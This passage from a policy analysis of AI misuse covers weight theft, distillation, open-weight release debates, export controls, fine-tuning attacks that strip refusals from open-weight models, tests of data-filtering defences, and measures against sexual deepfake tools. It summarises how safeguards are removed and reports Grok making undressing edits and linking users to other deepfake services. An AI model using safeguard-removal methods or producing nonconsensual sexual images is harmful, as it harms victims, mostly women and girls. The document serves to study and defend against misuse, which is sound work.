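| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

A company at RAND's third security level could keep out most malicious users but would still be vulnerable to a determined rival state. RAND judged that reaching the fifth level would take years and require help from national security agencies.

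Many of the recommended measures are standard ways to reduce opportunities for theft. A company can store fewer copies of the weights, give fewer employees access to them and limit how fast data can leave the system. GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes, so copying them at one megabyte a second would take more than 17 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit would not affect customers much, because a model's written answers are tiny by comparison.

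Theft usually spreads a capability less widely than publication does. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret. But a leak can make the weights public. When Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in 2023, somebody posted the weights online within about a week.

### Distillation

Developers can distill a model by training another model on its answers, which requires enough of those answers but no break-in. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale. The resulting copy may lack the original's safeguards.

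Price does little to stop people from collecting a model's answers in bulk. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each from Opus 4.8 would cost $25,000 at its listed price, far less than the cost of training a leading model.

Providers therefore try to detect distillation. They can look for accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions, share payment details with other accounts or cover subjects too systematically for an ordinary customer. They can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which leaves a copier less to learn from. But detection is difficult because a company testing a new product may send a similar mix of questions, and a copier can spread its questions across many accounts. Detection can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a provider that sells answers to the public cannot prevent it completely.

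The law is unsettled too. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from American technology companies, published by Microsoft, defends distillation as a standard technique and asks lawmakers to punish only unlawful copying. That principle is reasonable, since developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. In practice, however, lawful and unlawful distillation use the same technique and differ only in whether the distiller has permission.

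### Why publication cannot be undone

Good security and careful monitoring don't help if another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The developer and the main download sites can delete their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using and sharing them. If 10,000 people have a copy and the authorities manage to delete 99.9% of them, ten copies remain, and each can be copied again within hours. Even the companies concede in their letter that developers cannot control weights once they are published.

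American export law generally exempts software that is freely available to the public. The Biden-era licensing scheme that the Trump administration dropped in 2025 also covered the weights of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, about 10^26 operations according to Timewell, a Japanese consultancy. The scheme exempted published weights, so a company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer but not to publish them.

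The exemption exists because a licence cannot bring back something everyone already has, and because restrictions on publishing raise questions of free speech. Any control therefore has to work before release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

The more developers there are, the harder it is to prevent every release. Suppose that each developer able to build a dangerous model has an independent 10% chance of publishing it in a given year. The chance that at least one publishes is 27% with three such developers and 65% with ten. If nine of the ten agree never to publish and the tenth publishes, the agreement has at most delayed the release. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call a related problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When several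 people can each take an irreversible step alone, the one who most underestimates its danger is the most likely to take it.

Publishing model weights can also be profitable, particularly for a company that is behind its competitors. Sharma (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and its revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since. A developer that is behind loses little by publishing its weights, even though doing so creates a risk for everyone.

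### The American debate over Chinese models

Independent tests found that Kimi K3 was within one generation of the leading American models, and its release increased the pressure on the US government to act. By September the Trump administration was reportedly considering several measures. The table compares them with rules already in force.

| Measure | Main effect | Who could still use the model |
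|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use (already law for DeepSeek on Pentagon systems) | Agencies remove the model | Everyone else |
| Trade blacklist, called the Entity List | The developer needs licences for American technology | Anyone with the weights |
| Legal liability for hosting | American cloud companies drop the model | People with their own chips or a foreign host |
| Financial sanctions | Firms avoid dealing with the developer | Anyone who has a copy and ignores the sanctions |
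| Ban on downloads | Law-abiding Americans stop using the model | Foreigners and anyone who breaks the law |

Sharma doubts that a download ban would be legal, and notes that every restriction Congress has actually passed concerns the government's own purchases.

Liability for hosts would have the largest practical effect, because the biggest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so most users rent access from a hosting company. Holding GLM-5.2 in memory at full size takes at least 19 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each and would cost about $490,000 in total. Willison found nine companies offering the model through OpenRouter the day after its release.

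It is a weak one, though. Nineteen H100s rent for about $38 an hour at $2 each, and a compressed copy of the model needs fewer. A malicious user could rent the chips from a general cloud company without saying what they were for, or use a host in another country. If liability drove American hosts out of the market, most honest customers would choose another model, but some of the people the rule was meant to stop would move to places where nobody monitored them.

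More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed the 24 July letter against broad restrictions. The letter argues that open weights promote competition, give customers control over their own data, and help defenders find flaws. Many signatories make money by selling chips, hosting or software to people who run open-weight models. The arguments may still be right, but the number of signatures is not independent evidence for them.

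### China's draft export controls

China may also restrict these models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including core technology for large language models, AI agents and systems that write malicious code. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts access through websites, apps and the interfaces that connect customers' software to a hosted model.

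This is almost the reverse of the American order in June. The United States cut foreigners off from a hosted model, whereas China would let foreigners keep using hosted models but control the transfer of the underlying technology. The Chinese approach fits the risk better in one respect, because a company that keeps its weights can monitor foreign users and cut them off later. It also lets Chinese companies keep earning money abroad.

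China's draft export controls would not affect weights that are already public. Their effect on new releases is less clear. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that installing a Chinese model on a foreign customer's own machines could need permission, but that exports of open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences. With automatic licences, officials would know about a release but would not normally stop it. If they excluded the most capable models from automatic licensing, those models might never become public. Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

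Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, and must continue until the revised list takes effect. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

Strict Chinese controls could reduce dangerous releases more than any American ban on using the models, since they would apply before publication and to the companies that publish most of the leading open-weight models. But Chinese officials would apply them in China's interests, so they could allow the release of a model that worries other countries and hold back a harmless one for commercial reasons. Developers outside China would also remain free to publish.

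### The case for open weights

Competition is the easiest benefit to measure. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 2025 data, that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by moving suitable work from closed models to open ones. Cheap alternatives also limit what closed providers can charge. But most of that saving comes from everyday tasks that do not need the most capable model, so restricting only the few most dangerous models would preserve much of it.

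Open weights also protect privacy. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Closed providers increasingly want to keep records for safety reasons, and Anthropic required customers to let it store their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. But open weights give an extortionist the same privacy as a hospital. A closed provider could offer vetted customers a service without stored records, but they would have to trust that it wasn't storing any.

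Researchers depend heavily on models with published weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of the 2026 papers it examined that used a single family of models relied on an open-weight one. Some safety research requires the weights because it examines or changes a model's internal workings. Developers could instead give researchers access to a closed model, but they would then choose who gets to check their work.

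Independence from suppliers became a much stronger argument for open weights after 12 June. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight through no fault of their own, and a foreign government could reasonably wonder which model would be next. No one can switch off a downloaded copy. Sharma replies that countries can still become dependent on the next version, and on the chips and cloud services sold with it. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that was really DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Still, users who have the weights can keep the model they already have, which no closed provider can guarantee.

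### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction point out that a mistake in publishing weights is permanent. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and add a filter, but the developer of a model with published weights can do neither. This is a reason to test models more strictly before publishing their weights than before a hosted release.

American policy has taken the opposite approach. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, so a company could face closer scrutiny for selling access to a model than for releasing its weights. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants the same review for every capable model and a ban on those that fail.

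Users can often remove a published model's safeguards, which is a reason to test the model without them before publication. If it is not dangerous even then, publishing it adds little risk.

Another objection is that a ban would stop only the law-abiding. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child abuse images despite imperfect enforcement, and that American law can reach the main download sites and cloud companies. The comparison with images is better, because images can be copied as easily as weights. Laws against those images make them harder to find, and a ban on a dangerous model would probably deter careless companies and casual offenders. It would do much less to stop a skilled group, which needs only one copy.

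The letter's signatories fear that restrictions would drive innovation overseas. An American test would bind Meta, which plans to publish a version of its Muse Spark model, but would not stop Moonshot from publishing in China. MacCarthy suggests negotiating common standards with Beijing and requiring the test for any model sold in the United States, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026. Even a narrow agreement to test the most capable models before publishing them would cover most developers who can currently release one, but more developers would fall outside it as training became cheaper.

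## Fine-tuning of open-weight models

Testing an open-weight model before publication can miss dangers that appear later, because people can change the model after downloading it. They mostly do this by fine-tuning. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarise doctors' notes, and a fraudster can use the same technique so that a model no longer refuses to write scam messages.

### Why fine-tuning is cheap

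Most of the cost of a model goes into the first stage of training. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model gets that stage for free and pays only for the fine-tuning. In an experiment described below, the original training used 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). A later attempt to add hazardous knowledge used 305 million, about 1/1,800 as many.

At the chip prices used earlier, the original training would cost about $32,000. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one attempt to add the knowledge costs about $50. The difference matters even more for larger models. In the billion-dollar example, an actor with $10,000 would have to wait more than five years to train a comparable model, but could start fine-tuning one the day it was published.

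Removing a model's refusals takes even less, since the model already has the ability to answer. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*, including five with extra protection against this. They could make every model answer harmful requests while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes also weakened refusals, so a careless developer who adapts a model for customer service could publish a less safe version without noticing.

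Some open-weight models hardly need fine-tuning to stop them refusing dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety organisation, gave it.

### Hosted and private fine-tuning

A company can also sell fine-tuning as a service and keep the weights. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer uses the resulting model over the internet. This gives the company several chances to stop misuse that it would not have if the weights were public.

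| Stage | Fine-tuning as a service | Fine-tuning downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The provider can check the customer and screen the examples | Nobody checks either |
| During training | The provider can add examples that reinforce refusals | The user decides what the model learns |
| After training | The provider can test the result and repair or withhold it | The user keeps whatever version works |
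| In use | The provider can filter answers, monitor requests and close the account | The user can switch off any filter that came with the model |

Hossain and colleagues cite research in which harmful training examples got past a provider's screening because they looked harmless. But a provider that discovers this later can still withdraw the altered model.

Once a model's weights are public, the only protection left is what the developer built into the model beforehand. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the European Union's code of practice for AI therefore encourages developers who publish weights to concentrate on safeguards before release.

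### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to find out in advance what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods.

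The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Afterwards it refused almost none and kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It practised biology on specialist questions, using a web browser, and cybersecurity on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions that the company wanted to answer:

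1. Could an attacker fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity? In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.
2. Would publication significantly advance the biological abilities available in open-weight models?

OpenAI would have counted a yes to either question against release, but it also considered other evidence, such as how attacks might happen and which safeguards were available.

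Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High". In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the two models were about equal on average. The usual summary, that gpt-oss stayed below o3, is therefore true of OpenAI's own biology tests but not of SecureBio's.

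In cybersecurity, the altered model scored below o3 on the hacking puzzles, and without hints neither model could break into any of the simulated networks. The extra training made little difference. Most failures came from poor time management, misusing tools or dropping promising approaches too soon, rather than from anything specific to hacking.

On the second question, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly so, on most of the biology tests. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the capabilities already available but would not advance them much.

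This standard is reasonable for judging a single release but works less well for a series of them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call it a moving target and object that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. If every developer may publish a model slightly better than the last one, open-weight models could eventually become very dangerous even though no single release seemed decisive. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

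The margin was also narrow. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology only the month before. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. With that lag, comparable open-weight models would have reached the same level by the middle of 2026. The gpt-oss result is therefore weak evidence about the models people can download now. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a similar test before release.

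### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all, instead of teaching it to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

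They then asked the models questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the harder version of the test, where the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

The filtered models also withstood much more retraining than models with other defences. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on scientific text about the missing subjects, the gap in knowledge lasted for up to 10,000 steps (each step is one small adjustment of the weights). Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred. Training on unrelated text did not close the gap either, though it quickly undid another defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

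The filter did not help when someone supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models, with each one, a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models then did well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding the rival defence kept the models from using the supplied text in this way, but no combination of defences worked against retraining and supplied text together.

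Leaving an ability out of a model reduces the opportunity for misuse by increasing the effort required, because an attacker has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. A refusal in a downloaded model may stop a careless user, who learns from it that the task is dangerous, but someone who wants to continue can remove the refusal with further training.

One skilled person can also alter a model once and publish the result for everyone else, whereas a car thief must defeat the immobiliser in every car. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. Someone could likewise restore the knowledge missing from a filtered model and share the result.

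### Do the defences hold up?

Research in 2026 has been discouraging for defences that try to make refusals permanent. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on four models by training for longer than the designers had. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. The defences mostly just delayed the attacker, although one kept harmful answers rare on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable. An attacker can decide how long to train after the developer has chosen a defence and released the model.

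Filtering training data has worked better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The effect was greater in larger models, and it lasted longer than the effect of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training.

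Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also repeatedly pushed the model away from medical text during training. An attacker then needed 2.1 million tokens of retraining to make a billion-parameter model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, compared with 100,000 tokens after filtering alone. That is still a small barrier, because a single H100 could process 2.1 million tokens in about half a minute with a model this small.

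The protection in *Deep Ignorance* also takes little computing to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. They also trained protein models without data on viruses and could restore the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that filtering's advantage could disappear, though they ran each test only three times and with little training.

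Filtering still looks like the most durable of these defences, but it cannot stop a group that has the right data and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands.

They expect the data to be the harder part. The research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training text, hundreds of times the cost of the computing. Dangerous material should also be harder to assemble than a research stand-in, because only an expert can judge whether it is correct. The need for such data would hold back an amateur much more than a state with its own biologists, and would hold back nobody if the right text were already easy to obtain.

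### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. A model is unlikely to work out the details of a rare laboratory procedure from novels and news reports, so removing the few texts that describe the procedure leaves the model without those details.

The filter has to be thorough, though. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same cut. If 100 documents explain a fact, halving them leaves 50, which may be enough for a model to learn it. The comparison is only rough evidence because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a developer cannot assume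 a filter has worked without testing the finished model.

A very narrow filter may fail too. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole field of science gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic. But a wide filter takes more away from honest users, since someone developing a vaccine needs much of the same virology as someone planning an attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a model could give vetted researchers the missing documents to use with it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot choose who adds them.

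Hacking skills are much harder to separate out. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of code as fixing it, so a developer who removed everything useful to an attacker would be left with a poor programming assistant. If gpt-oss failed at hacking in the test mainly because it was bad at long tasks in general, a model that is better at them will probably be better at hacking, even if its developer never trains it on hacking. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open question for filtering.

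Filtering training data is also a poor way to change how a model behaves, because rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on a few rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained without toxic and generally harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist retraining better than ordinary models.

### Where a blocked user would go

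Neither OpenAI nor O'Brien and colleagues measured what people do when a model cannot help them, but there are three obvious alternatives.

One way to give a model knowledge it lacks is to search for the information and supply it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the answer, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds limited help. It might still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining several. Human experts search their own subject better than novices do, and models with background knowledge may likewise search better than models without it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks the background knowledge still does worse at complex tasks even when it can search.

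A user could also **ask an expert**. Experts are scarce, and they may refuse a strange request, ask what it is for or tell somebody about it. In routine activity theory, the expert is a guardian, unlike a model on a private computer. Displacement to an expert would therefore make society safer, even if the user kept trying.

The easiest option is to use **another model**, if a comparable open-weight one still has the knowledge. OpenAI's second question covered this possibility, since gpt-oss could add little if similar models were already available. Filtering one model likewise protects people only to the extent that the unfiltered alternatives are worse. Filtering would help much more if all developers did it before any of them published a model capable enough to make the missing knowledge dangerous.

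## Sexual deepfake tools

Open-weight models can already make *sexual deepfakes*, which are realistic sexual images or videos of real people who have not consented to them. It is therefore too late to prevent this ability by filtering training data. The tools are cheap and easy to find, and the models behind them run on a home computer. Governments and companies have tried many controls since 2025, and researchers have measured what happened after a few of them.

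### From specialists to apps

Faking a sexual image of a real person once took time and skill, first in a darkroom and later with photo-editing software. AI automated the work, and by 2023 websites open to anyone had replaced custom work on niche forums. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 sites where a user can upload a photograph of a real person and get a sexual image back, for as little as $1. Together, the sites had about 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, though someone who used several sites may be counted more than once.

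Most victims are women and girls. The Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* cites a survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined 24,105 items posted to an anonymous message board over 41 days and found that most targets were not celebrities.

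*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in six women in the European Parliament is depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. The figure includes women whose only association is a page linking their name to a deepfake tool. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were online at the time.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, shut down after a company it depended on stopped serving it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effects on three other sites.

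They used a method called *synthetic control*. For each section of a site where people shared or requested deepfakes, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted mix that had followed the same course before the two events. The estimated effect in any later week is

effect = posts in the deepfake section − sum of (weight × posts in each comparison section)

They then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had affected that section instead. If the deepfake section differs from its mix by more than any other section differs from its own, the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

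| Section | Average change in posts per week | Rank among sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Message board, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The closure and the new law did not stop activity on these sites, but they may not have caused the increase. Activity on Website A began to exceed that of its comparison mix in mid-March, weeks before either event. The comparison sections contained mostly ordinary pornography, so the method cannot separate the effect of the closure from the general spread of AI image tools.

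The increase also looks too large for displacement alone to explain. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts in seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Unless the MrDeepfakes users had recently become far more active, most of the extra posts must have had another cause. The origin of MrDeepfakes is a clearer case of displacement, because the site opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

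### Payment companies and model-sharing sites

Users can fine-tune an open-weight image model to imitate a particular person and share the result as a small add-on. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites a count of nearly 35,000 publicly available add-ons of this kind, most of them on model-sharing sites. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) describes a loophole at one of the main sites. The site's rules covered only the example images on a download page, so an add-on could stay up if those images were not explicit, even if it could produce explicit ones.

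In 2025 that site banned all models of real people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro link this change to the coming American law. They also report that a mainstream payment processor withdrew from the site, which turned to cryptocurrency. Nobody can say how much of the change was due to the processor's withdrawal, because both pressures came at about the same time.

Users moved some of the banned material to another host. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation which found that they had transferred about 5,000 add-ons. If these came from the 35,000, about one in seven reappeared there. The Next Web reports that the organisation AI Forensics audited tools on the second host and found that only 3% moderated their own output.

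Nobody knows how many add-ons people had already saved on their computers. Even an accurate count of removed files would not measure prevention, because one remaining copy can produce any number of images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) suggests studying whether the ban reduced the number of downstream apps, which would be a better test.

### App stores and advertising

Searches of the app stores have given conflicting results. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's store made specifically to create nude images. Two months later the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could remove clothes from a photograph. The results probably differ partly because Offlimits looked for apps made for this purpose, while the Tech Transparency Project counted any app capable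 of it.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found undressing apps in both stores in March 2026, but found none when it repeated the searches in June. The stores had evidently acted against apps that advertised the function openly. Nobody has measured whether fewer people made sexual deepfakes as a result, and ordinary photo editors can still be misused to make them.

Advertising bans have been harder to enforce. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 advertisements for these tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* found that sellers had switched to vaguer wording to avoid removal. Visits to ten leading sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025.

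Even a perfect advertising ban would miss most of the traffic. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced 161 million visits to the ten largest sites over three months:

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly | 52.5% |
| Search engines | 25% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

Advertisements matter somewhat more than this suggests, since someone who first finds a tool through an advertisement may later go straight to its site. But search engines are a more promising place to intervene. The three search engines most used in Britain linked to undressing tools on the first page of results, while six AI chatbots refused to list any.

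Sellers also pay people to promote their tools. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of one app on Reddit dwindled after a change to its terms of service in October 2025. But most of the leading promoters advertised more than one app, so they could easily switch to promoting another.

### The Grok controversy

Grok is an AI chatbot built into the social network X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that Grok gained picture editing in late December 2025, and that sexual deepfakes of women and girls then spread across X. Users made many of the requests publicly, in replies to women's own photographs. Grok's developer, xAI, limited access to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing edits on 14 January.

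The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted over 428,000 posts from November to the end of March in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted in the two weeks before 11 January. Users still posted about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok seemed to have stopped complying by then.

A company that hosts a model can therefore cut off a very popular form of abuse within weeks. The fall in requests is weaker evidence about users' motivation, because publicity was also fading. Some users immediately looked for a substitute. Patane saw people ask Grok which app had made an altered picture or which app was best, and Grok replied with links to other services, but nobody counted how many people followed them.

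### Criminal laws and the European ban

American authorities first used the Take It Down Act to seize websites in June 2026. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* reports that the main site had 200,000 user accounts and images of 14,000 people, and that French police arrested an alleged administrator. In September, New York prosecutors seized 12 more sites under a state law. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that the first man convicted under the federal Act received 15 years in prison the same month. Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices.

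These figures count removed sites and punished offenders, so they do not measure prevention. One man's long sentence is also little evidence of how likely any of the 200,000 account holders is to be punished, and the evidence on deterrence suggests that this likelihood matters more than the length of the sentence. Traces of a site can also remain online after it is seized. Shultz and colleagues found that search engines still listed pages from removed domains under the names of 26 members of the European Parliament.

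Britain went further than the United States on 6 February 2026 by making it a crime to create these images of adults or ask someone else to, even if nobody publishes them. An Act passed in April also criminalises supplying the tools and gives platforms 48 hours to remove reported images. No study has yet compared the amount of abuse before and after these changes.

An older British rule shows how hard it is to enforce such rules against foreign sites. Since July 2025, sites with pornography have had to check that British visitors are adults. On 1 April 2026, 163 of the 181 undressing sites were still accessible in Britain, and only two of them checked visitors' ages.

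The European Union's ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It forbids selling, supplying or using in the EU AI systems that make these images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* adds that officials have asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the tools from spreading.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still open in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites mostly relied on asking users to confirm that they had consent. In a test of ten sites with a computer-generated picture of a nonexistent person, none refused the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The one site that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law, according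 to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

A first-day test shows only that most sites had not yet complied. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, which provides a useful baseline. Researchers could estimate the ban's effect by counting visits to the same sites again in a year and comparing the change with that in countries without a ban. They would also have to look for new sites, because a drop in visits to the old ones could mean that users had moved.

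### When the model runs at home

At least two of the sites Mantzarlis tested sent photographs to a model they labelled as open-weight. Closing those sites would leave the model available to anyone able to run it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes communities whose members help one another make images on their own computers, where no company sees the request and no payment is needed. The remaining chokepoints are weaker than those for a website.

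| Chokepoint | Undressing website | Model on a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Search engines and app stores can remove it | They can hide guides and downloads |
| Payment | Card companies and app stores can refuse to handle it | None, unless the user sells images |
| Hosting | Web companies can cut off the site | Model-sharing sites can remove files, but saved copies remain |
| Distribution | Platforms can remove shared images | The same |
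| Social standing | Friends, schools and employers can condemn the act | The same, if they find out |

Hosting for commercial sites is highly concentrated. One company delivers or protects 58% of the 181 sites, and together with a second company, it covers about three quarters. If both refused to serve these sites, many would go offline at once. But operators can quickly move to another provider and often run several sites, so hosting companies would have to refuse service together and keep refusing it.

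**Payment** controls could discourage casual customers, as PayPal's action against an attack-for-hire site seems to have done. Some undressing sites partly avoid these controls by showing a familiar card checkout but settling the payment in cryptocurrency. Some also accept a messaging app's own currency, which customers buy through Apple's or Google's app store. Apple and Google could therefore block this payment route even for tools that are not in their stores.

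**Social standing** matters because many users treat the act as harmless or admire those who do it well. In one discussion, a user argued that an undressed image could not be illegal because the naked version did not really exist. Britain has made creating such images an offence, which removes that excuse if people know about the law. Search advertisements would be a cheap way to inform them, as was done to warn young people about attack-for-hire sites, and researchers could measure the effect by running the advertisements in some regions first.

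All these measures should work best on casual users, such as a teenager who searches for a tool and uses a free trial to make a deepfake of a classmate. Many may give up if the first page of results shows a warning and there is no free trial, but nobody has measured how many. Controls on search or payment affect committed users least, because they can learn to run a model at home.

Someone without those skills can still ask a committed user for help. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 22.6% of requests on one message board received a response, and that a small group did much of the work. A person who moved there from a website would often get nothing. But the request itself shows the victim's photograph to strangers, who may harass her or make more images. Police could reduce this kind of displacement by concentrating on that small group.

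### Why partial success is worth more here

Suppose people make 100,000 sexual deepfake images a month, and casual users make 80,000 of them. Controls that stopped half the casual users and none of the committed ones would prevent about 40,000 images a month. That would be a great improvement, even though the tools would still be available to the worst offenders.

The same result would be far less reassuring for catastrophic attacks, because one success among the remaining attempts may be enough to cause disaster. The people most able to cause a catastrophe are also likely to resemble the committed users rather than the casual ones.

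Unlike a released pathogen, a sexual deepfake can be taken down after someone posts it. Removing it can still spare the victim further harm, because much of the damage comes from people seeing and sharing it.

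## Screening of DNA orders

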